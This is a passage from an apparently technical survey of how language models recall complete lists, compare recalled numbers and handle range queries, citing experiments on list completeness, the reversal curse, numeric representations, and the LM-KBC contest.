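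That is fine as a prediction of text, since a sentence that starts this way can continue in nine correct ways. It becomes a problem when someone uses the probabilities to decide which answers are correct. Portugal has only one neighbour, and a model might give Spain 85% and Morocco, wrongly, 12%. A cut-off of 10% would accept all nine of Germany's neighbours, but it would also accept Morocco as a neighbour of Portugal. A cut-off of 15% would exclude Morocco, but it would also exclude all of Germany's neighbours. If a question has $n$ equally likely answers, the cut-off can be no higher than $1/n$, so setting it requires knowing $n$, which is part of what the question asks.

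Asking about each candidate separately avoids this problem. The probabilities of "yes" for "Does Germany border Poland?" and "Does Germany border France?" don't have to add up to 100%, so a single cut-off of 50% could work for every country. But someone has to supply the candidates, and the model has to be good at rejecting the wrong ones.

A chat model writes a list one item at a time. After each item, it divides the probability among the remaining correct items, any wrong ones, and the tokens that would end the list. It therefore predicts the order of the items and the end of the list in the same way it predicts any other text. Nine countries can appear in 9! = 362,880 orders, all equally correct, though the training text will contain some far more often than others.

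### Why 95% is not enough

Suppose a model recalls each item on a 30-item list with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. The probability that it produces the whole list is

$$0.95^{30} \approx 0.21$$

so about four lists in five will have something missing. For an even chance of a full list, the model would have to recall each item 97.7% of the time. For a 95% chance, it would need 99.8%.

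The usual scores hide this. Precision is the share of the listed items that are correct, recall is the share of the correct items that the list includes, and F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If the model in the example never adds a wrong item, its precision is 100%, its recall averages 95%, and its F1 is about 97%. Most of its lists are still incomplete, which few readers would guess from that F1. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) describes a closed-book test with a stricter measure. An error-free answer counts as complete if it contains every reference answer, and as partial if it contains only some of them. The measure is the share of error-free answers that are complete, $C/(C+P)$, where $C$ and $P$ are the shares of complete and partial answers.

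Items on a real list are neither independent nor equally easy to recall, so a model may complete more or fewer lists than a calculation that assumes they are would predict. A model tends to know facts about the same subject together, which raises the share of complete lists. If it knew 95% of lists perfectly and the other 5% not at all, its average recall and its share of complete lists would both be 95%. But most lists mix famous items with obscure ones, which lowers the share. If a model always recalls 27 of the 30 items and has a 50% chance with each of the other three, its average recall is again 95%, but it completes the list only 12.5% of the time. The items a model has already written also affect what it writes next. "Adenauer" makes "Erhard" a likely next chancellor, and a model that has skipped Erhard may never come back to him.

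### Early attempts

Heinzerling and Inui (2020) kept one object per subject and discarded the rest. In *Can LMs Store and Retrieve 1-to-N Relational Knowledge?*, Nagasawa, Heinzerling, Inui and a colleague (2023) kept them all. They trained two small pretrained models, BART and T5, on facts about parents with two to four children and film directors with two to four films. They first taught each fact separately, so that "Tom has a child named" was followed by Emma in one example, Lucas in another and Olivia in a third. To test what the models had stored, they took as many of the top-ranked answers as the parent had children, so the test didn't measure whether the models had stored the number of children. The models had memorized nearly 90% of the objects.

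The second experiment asked for the whole set at once. The models learned the single facts for all 3,000 subjects of each kind, and also practised writing out full lists for some of them. The researchers then tested them on 600 subjects whose lists they had never written. An answer counted as correct only if nothing was missing and nothing was added. These are the better model's results after the most practice:

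| Objects per subject | Children of a parent | Films of a director |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49.5% | 44.2% |
| 3 | 20.7% | 26.3% |
| 4 | 2.7% | 11.3% |

If the models had recalled each object independently 90% of the time, they would have completed 81% of the two-object lists and 66% of the four-object lists. Storage therefore explains only a small part of the failure. The models mostly gave a wrong name or repeated one when there were two objects, and mostly left names out when there were four. Of BART's 587 wrong answers about parents with four children, 406 left out a child.

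Singhania, Razniewski and Weikum (2023), in *Extracting Multi-valued Relations from Language Models*, tried to read sets of answers from BERT's probabilities. For seven relations, such as a country's neighbours or a musician's instruments, they had BERT-large rank 500 candidates and removed those of the wrong type. They then compared several rules for choosing which of the rest to accept. Even the best possible cutoff for each list would have given an F1 of only 61.3%, because BERT ranked some correct objects too low and left others out.

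| Rule for accepting candidates | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top $k$, with $k$ tuned in advance | 54.1% | 50.8% | 49.5% |
| All above a tuned probability | 57.9% | 59.2% | 47.4% |
| As many as the model says there are | 27.7% | 59.5% | 35.1% |
| Those the model confirms when asked | 9.1% | 45.3% | 8.0% |

The last two rules are the obvious ways around the cut-off problem, but both did badly. When the researchers asked for the number of objects ("Italy borders a total of ___ countries"), BERT almost always gave a number above ten, although the true averages were between one and ten. When they asked it to verify a candidate, it tended to answer "yes" for nearly every one. Current models are surely better at both tasks, but the rank-and-cut approach is hard to apply to them because, as Singhania and colleagues point out, the items a model has already written distort the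 probabilities of later items.

*KAMEL* (Kalo and Fichtel, 2022) tested left-to-right language models with up to 13 billion parameters on 234 Wikidata relations. The best model had an F1 of 17.6%, compared with 52.9% on LAMA. It did best on questions with one answer. Its F1 was a little above 5% on questions with two answers and between 1% and 5% on those with more. These low scores have causes besides the length of the list. Each prompt included ten worked examples, and when all ten had a single answer, nothing in the prompt showed that the model should give several. Some questions with many answers were also about obscure subjects. The model scored 0% on "shares border with", but most of those questions were about the neighbours of small municipalities.

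### Recalling everything, then subtracting

A model listing Chinese cities has to recall cities without repeating any. It could select a different city at each step, or it could recall all of them at every step and rule out those already listed. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, found that a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral and an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta both do the second.

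The researchers asked each model for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor, and analysed only the cases where all three answers were correct. These made up about 70% of the cases for countries but only 10% to 15% for artists and actors. The marking was strict, so "Mission: Impossible" counted as wrong if the database had only "Mission: Impossible – Fallout". They then took the output of each attention and feed-forward layer just before the model wrote the next item and converted it into scores for the three answers, much as the logit lens does.

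In the middle layers, attention copies information about the subject ("China") to that point. The feed-forward layers then raise the scores of all three answers, including those the model has already given. In the late layers, from around layer 28, attention to an answer already in the text, such as "Beijing", lowers its score, and the feed-forward layers lower it further. The highest-scoring answer is then a city that isn't on the list yet.

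To check which words matter, Yan and Jia added noise to the subject or to the earlier answers, then restored individual components to their original state. Restoring the most important components changed the probability of the right answer by about 55 percentage points in both cases, so the model depends on the earlier answers as well as the subject. They also isolated what attention takes from particular words and found that, in the late layers, the information from earlier answers lowered those answers' scores. When they cut off attention to "Beijing", a city already listed, the feed-forward layers suppressed Beijing less but also gave less support to the cities that should come next. An item already on the list therefore helps the model recall other items and makes it less likely to repeat that item.

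The evidence covers two fairly small models, one prompt wording for each kind of question, and lists of exactly three items. Since the prompt fixed the length, we can't tell from the experiments what makes a model end a longer list. But the mechanism Yan and Jia describe suggests why a model can easily omit correct answers. In their account, the model repeats the whole recall for every item, and its only record of progress is the text it has written, so an item that ranks second at every step is never listed.

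### Lists in their usual order

The items listed first tend to follow a familiar sequence. In *The Canonical Order Problem*, Schrader, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested 37 sets with a fixed membership, from the six Nobel Prize categories to 267 popes, and assigned each set its most common order. That order was chronological for 15 sets (including the ten German chancellors), numerical for 10, alphabetical for 8, and of another kind for 4.

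They asked for a bulleted list of all the members and wrote the beginning of the model's answer themselves. That beginning contained no items, the first item in the usual order, one item from anywhere in the order, or several items in random order. The model had to continue from there. These are the average F1 scores of Google's Gemma 3 models on the nine sets with more than 50 members:

| Start of the list | 1 billion parameters | 4 billion | 12 billion | 27 billion |
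|---|---|---|---|---|
| No items | 36.3 | 50.2 | 80.9 | 85.1 |
| First item | 36.4 | 66.2 | 82.6 | 83.4 |
| One random item | 24.6 | 49.6 | 72.8 | 81.6 |
| Several shuffled items | 13.0 | 34.6 | 48.2 | 57.5 |

The largest model scored 26 points lower when a list started with shuffled items instead of the usual first item. For sets with fewer than 15 members, the drop was only about 6 points. Models from Meta, Mistral and OpenAI showed the same tendency. A knowledge base doesn't have this weakness because its results are unordered.

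Schrader and colleagues' scores don't fully support their conclusion that starting with the first item always works best. The 27-billion-parameter model did slightly better on large sets with no starting item, and so did the 12-billion-parameter model on smaller ones. Some of the benefit of a starting item may also come from showing the model the format, since models with no example to follow often added comments that made their items harder to match. The experiment also lacks a control that started with several items in the usual order, so we can't tell how much of the 26-point drop comes from the shuffling and how much from the longer start. Starting with a single random item is a cleaner comparison, and it lowered the largest model's score by less than 2 points.

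The internal evidence comes from the 12-billion-parameter model, which has 48 layers. For 12 of the sets, the researchers used the logit lens to see how each layer ranked the remaining items. They compared this ranking with the usual order using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Up to about layer 25 or 30, the starting item made little difference. After that, the correlation rose to around 0.5 if the list began with the usual first item, and was lower the later the starting item came in the order. When the list began with the last item, the model mostly lost the order rather than reversing it.

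For example, after "Mercury", the other seven planets moved to the top of the ranking from about layer 20, and later layers arranged them by distance from the sun. Schrader and colleagues therefore describe three phases, in which the model retrieves the candidates, sorts them and selects the next one. This fits Yan and Jia's account, in which the model also recalls all the candidates before choosing between them. The model probably sorts the candidates because training text usually presents such sets in the same order, though nobody has tested this by training a model on shuffled lists.

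For the 34 Formula 1 world champions, the researchers tracked how every name ranked as the model wrote its list. When the list began with Giuseppe Farina, the first champion, the model continued more or less chronologically. When the list began with Max Verstappen, the model gave fewer names, in no clear order. Even the list that began with Farina left out some champions. The researchers plotted three of these, and all three ranked high, especially early on, but never first. Three drivers in one run are thin evidence for a general rule, but they show that a model can leave out an item it was close to writing.

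The natural way to fill gaps in a list with a model is to paste in the items one already has and ask for the rest. If those items are in no particular order, the prompt is close to the condition in which the models did worst. For example, when given nine random German states, the 12-billion-parameter model tended to omit Bremen, although it would most likely have named all 16 states if it had listed them alphabetically on its own.

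### Scores in open competition

The sets in *The Canonical Order Problem* are famous, and none is empty. A yearly contest, held since 2022, sets a harder task. Given a subject and a relation, a system has to return every correct object, whether there are none, one or hundreds, without web search or any other outside source of facts. In 2025, all competitors had to use the same model, Qwen3-8B (Kalo, Razniewski and colleagues, 2025, *LM-KBC 2025*). The 2026 rules allowed any open models with up to 32 billion parameters in total, but no fine-tuning (AKBC, 2026).

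Both contests used the same six relations. For each relation, the table gives the best F1 among the five 2025 systems and the score of one 2026 entry. *REAP* (Bui, Do and Nguyen, 2026) describes that entry, which ran on a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters.

| Relation | Correct answers | Best in 2025 | REAP, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries that border a country | none to many | 89% | 95% |
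| Stock exchanges that list a company | none to several | 55% | 73% |
| City where a person died | none or one | 56% | 53% |
| Area of a place | one number | 32% | 77% |
| Capacity of a venue | one number | 15% | 23% |
| Winners of an award | up to hundreds | 18% | 37% |

REAP scored 62% overall, about twice the organisers' simple baseline of 30%. It didn't finish in the top three, so the best overall score of 2026 is higher. The two columns are only roughly comparable, because the organisers corrected the answers and renamed ambiguous subjects between the contests, and the 2026 models could be much larger.

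Borders and awards are both one-to-many relations, but scores are much higher for borders. Countries have few neighbours, and many texts list them, whereas an award can have hundreds of winners, most of them obscure. The training data for the contest includes the Nobel Prize in Physics, with 229 recipients, and another set includes the fellows of an AI society, with 350. The award scores are also the least certain, since each test set contains only ten awards. Long lists are not the only thing that makes a relation hard, since results are also poor for venue capacity, where the answer is a single number.

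### When the correct answer is nothing

For three of the six relations, the right answer can be an empty list. Mauritius has no land border, a private company is not listed on a stock exchange, and a living person has no city of death. A question that assumes there is an answer makes a model less likely to return an empty list.

In the 2025 scores for cities of death, the organisers' baseline had a recall of 65% but a precision of only 8%. This makes sense if it named a city for almost everyone and the scoring gave full recall whenever there was nothing to find. If so, about 57 of the 100 people had no city in the answer key, and a program that returned an empty list for every person would have had an F1 of about 57%, slightly better than the 56% of the best real system. Empty answers can also raise precision. One entry had a precision of 70% on award winners with a recall of zero, presumably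 because it returned nothing for seven of the ten awards and the scoring treats an empty list as free of errors.

REAP deals with empty answers by adding a check to the prompt before the lookup. The model must first establish whether a person is still alive, or whether a company is private, a non-profit, or a subsidiary without its own listing. If so, it must return an empty list. On the validation set, which the team used for development, removing these checks lowered F1 from 50% to 36% for cities of death and from 76% to 57% for stock exchanges. Many of the errors must therefore have been answers to questions that had no correct answer, and a simple instruction prevented many of them.

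However, the instruction also tells the model to return an empty list when it lacks the information. This makes sense in a contest whose answer key is empty both for living people and for people whose city of death is unknown. But it merges two cases that Wikidata's editors can distinguish with "no value" statements. A reader of an empty list from REAP can't tell whether the person is alive or the model lacks the city of death.

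A prompt that supplies facts can state whether the closed-world or the open-world assumption applies to them. *ClosureBench* (2026) tests whether models adjust their answers when only that statement changes. Facts stored in the weights come with no such statement. A model may have read that a list was complete, but nothing marks the items it can recall as the whole list.

### Asking again

To get a more complete list, users can ask "Any others?", run the same prompt several times and merge the results, or let the model reason first. There is good reason to expect this to help. The missing Formula 1 champions had ranked high, so another attempt with some randomness might well have produced them. In Calderon and colleagues' test, reasoning also helped models recall many of the stored facts they couldn't recall directly.

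Merging the lists from several attempts recovers more correct items but also collects errors. Suppose a model recalls each of 30 items with a probability of 80% on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. A single attempt lists all 30 about once in 800 times. After three attempts, each item has appeared at least once with a probability of $1 - 0.2^3 = 99.2\%$, and the merged list contains all 30 items 79% of the time. But if there are 50 plausible wrong names, each with a 10% chance of appearing on any attempt, the merged list will also contain between 13 and 14 of them on average. Keeping only names that appear at least twice removes many of these, but it also removes correct names that the model rarely recalls, so merging still requires choosing a cut-off.

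REAP provides the most direct evidence on whether repetition works. For awards, it queries the model six times, with one general prompt, four covering successive periods from the award's beginnings to the 2020s, and a final one for less prominent or non-Western winners. For borders, it uses a single prompt that has the model check east, west, south and north in turn. When Bui and colleagues replaced these with simple one-pass questions, overall F1 on the validation set fell from 65% to 59%, and the score for awards fell from 25% to zero. Splitting an award by period may help partly because it keeps the names close to chronological order, though they didn't test this.

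The model scored 43% overall when asked directly, with no reasoning and none of these aids. The team attributes the whole 22-point difference to reasoning, which probably overstates its effect. Without the aids, the model's F1 on borders was only 27%, while the 2025 baseline scored 70% on the same relation with a model a third of the size. A model with 24 billion parameters almost certainly stores the neighbours of most countries, and it could surely have named a few winners of some of the ten awards in a single pass. These very low scores seem to reflect trouble with the required output format more than gaps in memory. Some of the full system's gain must therefore come from getting the model to write down what it could already recall.

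Even with six passes, REAP had an F1 of only 37% on awards. In 2025, the best system for awards also split each award into smaller questions and merged the answers. It found 21% of the winners on average, and 16% of the names it returned were correct. An 8-billion-parameter model may not have stored most of the winners, and repeated prompting can't recover facts it never stored. Larger models will do better because they store more. Repetition can also help them more, because a larger share of their misses are facts they stored but failed to recall.

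Repeating a prompt doesn't show when the list is complete. For the German states, a user or a reasoning model can count the names and compare the total with 16, a number that many texts mention. Few texts give an up-to-date count of the winners of a minor award. If a seventh prompt produces two new names, they may be the last ones missing, the first of many, or inventions. The same problem affects whole tables, where every row has several cells to fill, and attempts to extract a model's facts in bulk. A Wikidata query can also miss winners because nobody has entered them, but running it again won't find more.

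## Finding the entities whose value falls in a range

A request for all German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants also requires a complete list, but here a number determines which cities belong on it. To answer from memory, the model has to recall a city's population and compare it with the limit. It also has to use the population range to find every city that qualifies, without being given a list of cities to check.

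A database finds every city with at least 100,000 people by using a sorted index of populations, in which each value is linked to its city. The software starts at 100,000 and reads every entry from there to the end, so it doesn't need a list of candidate cities.

Researchers have mostly tested the four abilities one at a time. They have tested them together mainly by running SQL queries with numerical conditions against a model. SQL is the usual language for querying databases made of tables.

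### Recalling the number

In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) examined whether a model's internal vectors put entities in numerical order. For each of six properties, including birth year, population and elevation, they took 1,000 popular entities from Wikidata and asked Llama 2 13B questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" They recorded the number the model gave and the vector at the last token of the entity's name, about 30% of the way through the layers. They then used partial least squares regression to find the few directions in the vectors that vary most closely with the numbers.

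Seven directions in the 5,120-dimensional vectors were enough to predict the model's stated birth years with an $R^2$ of 0.91. An $R^2$ of 1 is a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. For the other properties, $R^2$ was at least 0.79, except for elevation, where it was 0.43.

To find out whether the model uses these directions, the researchers pushed the vectors along them and asked the questions again. For Popper, who was born in 1902, increasingly strong pushes along one birth-year direction changed the answer to 1929, 1957, 1968 and finally 2012, and pushes the other way gave 1882 and 1880. The answers for population were less orderly. The model's original answer for the Saxon town of Zittau was 40,000 people, but the smallest push upwards gave 10 million, and stronger ones gave 1.3 billion and 7.5 billion, roughly the populations of China and the world.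 Over 100 new entities per property, the rank correlation between the push and the answer averaged 0.84 for birth year and 0.65 for population. It was 0.88 for elevation, although elevation had been the hardest property to read from the vectors.

The directions are not very specific. In Llama 2 13B, pushing along a direction had an average correlation of 0.85 with the property it targeted and 0.58 with the others. Some of this overlap makes sense, because a person born later usually dies later too. But the directions may also partly reflect a general direction for larger numbers.

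These directions arrange entities by value, as a sorted index does, but the vector for Popper exists only after his name appears in the prompt. The researchers could then find his place among the birth years, but they had no way to find Popper by starting from 1902.

Recall also depends on how the request ends. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) taught small models invented facts written as plain statements. One model completed 99% of the population statements correctly, but gave the right figure only 4% of the time when the request was a list item ending in a colon. For birth years, the scores were 99% and 34%. A second model was trained on these facts in the same way, but had earlier seen other facts in five different forms, none of them the list form tested. It scored 98% or more on list items for both properties.

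The earlier facts could even be about a different relation. Practice with currencies raised later recall of capitals from about 1% to 94%, averaged over two unfamiliar forms of request. Commercial models have seen requests in a great many forms, so a gap as large as 99% versus 4% is unlikely in them. Still, Jang and colleagues found that the last few words before the answer matter most, and a range query never ends by asking for one city's population.

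### Comparing two numbers

Heinzerling and Inui left open whether a model uses its numerical directions to compare two people's ages. They and other researchers studied this question in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2024). They removed the entities whose values Llama 3 8B couldn't state correctly, then asked it 5,000 yes-or-no questions such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" With the best of ten wordings, the model answered correctly 75.6% of the time for birth years, 74.8% for death years and 56% for latitudes. Guessing would give about 50%.

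Pushing the second person's vector along the main birth-year direction changed the model's answers more often than pushing it in a random direction, provided the push came in the first half of the layers. There was little difference for latitude. The model therefore seems to use the birth-year direction in comparisons, although the researchers counted every changed answer, whether or not it changed in the expected direction. The model must also rely on something else, because it gets a quarter of the comparisons wrong even when it can recall both years.

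In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected ten numerical attributes from Wikidata, including river length, city population, stadium capacity and the heat of chilli peppers, with up to 1,000 entities for each. They asked ten open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters which of two entities had the higher or lower value, testing every pair in six wordings and in both orders. They also asked for each number separately, so they could work out which answer the model's own numbers implied.

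Every model would have compared entities more accurately if its answers had matched the numbers it produced. The smallest models were barely more accurate than guessing. Accuracy rose with size, but not always because larger models produced better numbers. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B produced more useful numbers than some much larger models but still did worse on the comparisons.

Lehmann and colleagues then measured the influence of three cues that have nothing to do with the numbers: the order of the names in the question, the popularity of each entity, and how closely its name is associated with words such as "longest". In ordinary data these cues often agree with the truth, since the highest mountain is also the most famous. The researchers therefore selected questions in which every combination of right and wrong cues appeared equally often. For each cue, they divided the accuracy when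 it pointed to the right answer by the accuracy when it pointed to the wrong one:

| Cue | Ratio of accuracies |
|---|---|
| Order of the two names | strongest of the three, nearly 2 in Qwen3-1.7B |
| Popularity | about 1.1 to 1.25 |
| Association with words for "large" | about 1.05 to 1.15 |
| The model's own stated numbers | about 1.5 in the largest models |

A simple formula based on these three cues predicted the smallest models' answers better than the values those models recalled did. Larger models relied more on their recalled values, especially when the two values were far apart or the recalled values were close to the true ones.

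The popularity cue is the most worrying one for range queries. If it works the same way with a fixed limit, a model may include a famous small town in a list of large cities and omit a large but obscure city. However, these results may overstate the difficulty, because comparing a value with a stated limit requires recalling only one number, and there is no second name, so the order of names can't affect the answer. The city scores are also flawed because the researchers asked for each city's population including its metropolitan area, but didn't specify this in the comparison questions. A model could therefore answer both correctly and appear to contradict itself.

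Letting the Qwen3 models write out their reasoning first raised their accuracy by only 5 to 9 percentage points. In the reasoning that the researchers read, the models often settled on an answer before giving any numbers, or gave different numbers than when asked directly. A 1,024-token limit also cut some of the reasoning short.

Allen-Zhu and Li had found a larger benefit from written steps in Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, where they controlled everything the model had read. They trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then fine-tuned them to compare two people's birth months. After practice on 50,000 people, a model that could already state nearly everyone's birth date got 85.6% of new comparisons right, and 99% if it wrote down both months first. They also gave each of 100 university subjects an arbitrary score from 0 to 99 and asked which of two people had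 the higher-scoring subject. The model scored 53.9% without written steps, hardly better than guessing, and 99.6% with them. Practice with written steps didn't help when the model had to answer directly.

GPT-4 had similar trouble in 2023. It could state the test celebrities' birth dates 99% of the time, but compared them correctly only 71.1% of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950, and 52.3% for those born between 1900 and 1910. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the training text contained fewer examples for the earlier decade. But birth dates within a single decade are also closer together, which makes them harder to compare. Allen-Zhu and Li described the weakness as possibly inherent to language models, which now looks too pessimistic, since Gemini 3 Pro could usually add two recalled numbers without writing either down.

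Models can also have difficulty when the limit and the recalled value are in different formats, such as "1.5 million" and "1,869,473". Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked models which of two numbers was larger when one was in scientific notation, as in 5.7 × 10² and 580. Both numbers were in the prompt, so the models didn't have to recall them. Seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered only 50% to 70% of the questions correctly, although models had no trouble when both numbers were in the same notation. GPT-4.1 scored 94%.

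Yuchi and colleagues also trained a probe on each open model, a simple classifier that reads the answer from the model's internal vectors. The probes were right 93.5% to 98.9% of the time, so the information was present inside the models. Comparing the probes with the models' written answers isn't quite fair, though, because the probes had training examples for this task and the models had just one example in the prompt. Fine-tuning the models on the same task brought the average accuracy of their written answers to 91.6%, and adding the probe's error to the training objective raised it to 94.8%.

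Even GPT-4.1 made most of its mistakes when the two numbers were close. A probe that estimated each number's size separately did no better than chance when the numbers differed by less than about 15%.

### From a value back to a name

Recall and comparison start with a name, but searching a sorted index starts with a value, which is much harder for language models. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues named this problem the reversal curse. After training on "A is B", a model often fails to answer a question that gives B and asks for A. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping A and B doesn't always produce a valid question. The reverse of "Osnabrück has 166,257 inhabitants" is "Which city has 166,257 inhabitants?"

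The reversal curse arises because models learn to predict each word from the words before it. The sentence about Osnabrück gives the name before the number, so training on it makes "166,257" more probable after "Osnabrück" but doesn't make "Osnabrück" more probable after "166,257".

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, proved this for a simplified transformer with one layer. It receives a subject $s$ and a relation $r$, represented by the vectors $z_s$ and $z_r$, and scores all possible answers with a single trained matrix $W$:

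$$\text{scores} = \tfrac{1}{2} W z_s + \tfrac{1}{2} W z_r$$

Each entity has its own column in $W$, which holds what that entity contributes to the score of every answer. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" raises Bob's score in Alice's column. But in Bob's column, Alice gets the same score as every other wife in the data, so when asked for Bob's wife, the model is no more likely to name Alice than any of the others.

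The researchers address this by adding seemingly pointless statements, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". In the simplified model, the simplest matrix that fits both these statements and the original facts also gives Alice the highest score as Bob's wife. In a real model with 1 billion parameters, adding such statements raised accuracy on reversed questions from almost zero to 50%. But each husband in this work has exactly one wife, whereas many towns can have about the same population and thousands of well-known people share a birth year.

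Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether a model could name a person when given the values of their attributes. Every biography in their data began with the person's name, followed by six attributes, so these questions reversed the order of the text. For half of the people, the training data also included the reversed questions with their answers, so that the model could learn the task. For the other half, the model scored close to zero, even when the question listed all six attributes and asked only for a first name. Larger models, more data and five differently worded biographies per person didn't help. Accuracy improved only when the training text put some of the attributes before the name, which meant the question was no longer reversed.

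Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that language models can't serve as databases. They found that GPT-4, given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, produced the next one 65.9% of the time but the previous one only 0.8% of the time. But with the Bible, it could find the previous verse by writing down the verse number, subtracting one and recalling the verse with that number. Verse numbers appear both before and after their verses in the training data, so they work much like an index.

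Some training methods avoid the reversal curse by hiding words anywhere in a sentence, so the model sometimes has to predict the name from the value. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) compared two of these methods on facts about invented celebrities. A fine-tuned BERT-large answered 86.4% of the reversed questions correctly and Google's Gemma 3 4B 45%, while ordinary next-word training left accuracy near zero. When the researchers never hid the celebrity's name during training, both scores fell to 0%.

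The internal vectors for a fact and its reverse were no closer to each other than Coda-Forno and colleagues would expect for two separate facts, so the researchers think the models had stored a second entry for the reverse direction. Lu and colleagues' measurements of storage space also suggested this. A database index is also a second copy of the data in a different order, but the software builds it automatically from the records and updates it whenever a record changes, whereas a model needs training examples for each direction.

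Diffusion language models fill in hidden words in any order instead of writing from left to right. According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), this weakens the asymmetry but doesn't eliminate reversal failures. Direction can matter even when the facts are in the prompt. In *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026), a model learned to follow a chain of lookups through a table almost perfectly when the known item came first on each line, but it made little progress when it had to find the known item on the right and return the one on the left.

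Current commercial models do far better on real facts than these experiments might suggest. In the study by Calderon and colleagues, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. Reasoning reduced this gap from 9 percentage points to 2. With multiple-choice questions, 9 of the 13 models did better in reverse. The scores are probably high partly because the web states well-known facts many times, sometimes with the object first. The researchers also ensured that every question had a single correct answer, so a model never had to list everyone who fitted the description.

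Ordinary text also contains the answers to some range queries. Many pages say that four German cities (Berlin, Hamburg, Munich and Cologne) have more than a million inhabitants, and a model can repeat this without recalling or comparing any populations. A database can apply a limit of 137,000 as easily as a limit of a million, but a model is much less likely to have read a list of the cities with more than 137,000 inhabitants, so an unusual limit is a better test.

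### Close to the limit

If the values don't lead to the cities, the natural alternative is to name candidates and check each of them. The checks are only as good as the recalled numbers, and small errors matter most near the limit. Suppose a city has 105,000 inhabitants, 5% more than a limit of 100,000, and a model recalls populations with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 10% of the true value. For a true value $v$, a limit $L$ and a relative error $\sigma$, the probability of wrongly excluding the city is

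$$P(\text{excluded}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{L - v}{\sigma v}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{100{,}000 - 105{,}000}{10{,}500}\right) \approx 0.32$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given point. The model would leave this city out about three times in ten, although an answer that is 10% off would look quite good as an estimate. The risk falls quickly as the population rises:

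| True population | Chance of wrong exclusion |
|---|---|
| 101,000 | 46% |
| 105,000 | 32% |
| 110,000 | 18% |
| 120,000 | 5% |
| 150,000 | 0.04% |

The effect on a whole list depends on how many cities are close to the limit. City sizes often follow a rough rule called Zipf's law, under which half as many cities exceed 200,000 inhabitants as exceed 100,000. Averaging the formula over such a distribution gives

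$$\text{share wrongly excluded} \approx \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,\sigma$$

With an error of 10%, the model would therefore miss about 4% of the qualifying cities and wrongly include about as many that fall just short. In a country with 80 qualifying cities, its list would omit about three and include about three that don't belong. The complete list is almost never right, even though each individual check usually is.

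Real errors are less regular. A model may recall one population exactly and give another from an old census or for the wrong area. Lehmann and colleagues found that the models' errors were smallest for atomic numbers, which never change, and largest for people's social media followers, which change constantly. Averaging three attempts would reduce the risk for the city of 105,000 from 32% to about 20% if errors were independent between attempts, but a model that has learned an outdated figure will probably give the same figure each time.

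### Checking every candidate

Checking candidates one by one suits a language model in some ways. Every question starts with a name, so the reversal curse doesn't apply, and the model can write down each number before comparing it with the limit. The model also doesn't have to search a long block of figures, which models have often done badly. In *Exposing Numeracy Gaps*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) put lists of numbers averaging about 3,700 tokens into the prompt and asked, for instance, which position between 20 and 80 held the smallest number. DeepSeek-V3 answered 27% of such comparison questions correctly, where guessing would give 12.5%. That result is from a 2024 model, and counting positions was part of the difficulty. Writing out one comparison per city requires neither counting nor searching.

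The weak point is the list of candidates. A check can remove a city that doesn't qualify, but it can't add one that the model never named. The share of qualifying cities in the final answer is therefore

$$\text{final recall} = \text{share of qualifying cities listed} \times \text{share of those that pass the check}$$

If 80 cities qualify and the model lists 68 of them, a check that accepts 96% of qualifying cities leaves about 65, and a perfect check leaves 68. More careful checking cannot recover the 12 cities the model didn't list, and long lists from a model tend to have such omissions.

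Asking for a longer list first can help. A model could name every city it places above 80,000 and then check each one against 100,000. If the first step had the same 10% error, it would exclude the city of 105,000 only about 1% of the time. The decision then depends on the check, which can use written steps and several attempts. But the lower limit doesn't help with cities that the model leaves out for other reasons, such as obscurity. Large cities tend to be famous, so most of those omissions will have populations fairly close to the limit. Fame is a poor guide to elevation or year of foundation, so a town missing from those lists could belong anywhere in the range.

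The method works best when another condition in the query narrows the candidates to a small, familiar set. For the query about chancellors born in places with more than 100,000 people, a model can start from a list of chancellors. None of the three birthplaces in that example has a population near 100,000, so a 10% error would not change which ones qualify. A request for everyone born in 1902 provides no such list. The model would have to name candidates from everything it has stored about people, and it would miss anyone it didn't name, even if it stated every birth year correctly.

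## Facts that hold only for a time or a place

Unlike a person's year of birth, the holder of an office changes, so text written over several decades contains several right answers to the question of who is chancellor of Germany. A knowledge base keeps these answers apart by storing dates with them. A language model has to learn from its training text which answer belongs to which year, although most sentences don't mention a year.

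### Dates and places in YAGO2

As Hoffart, Suchanek and colleagues explain in *YAGO2* (2012), every triple in that knowledge base has an identifier, and the identifier can be the subject of further triples. Two relations, `occursSince` and `occursUntil`, give a fact its dates, and a third, `occursIn`, gives it a place. With slightly simplified names, two facts look like this:

```
#1  Merkel heldOffice ChancellorOfGermany
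#2  #1 occursSince 2005-11-22
#3  #1 occursUntil 2021-12-08

#4  BobDylan wasBornIn Duluth
#5  #4 occursSince 1941-05-24
#6  #4 occursUntil 1941-05-24
#7  #4 occursIn Duluth
```

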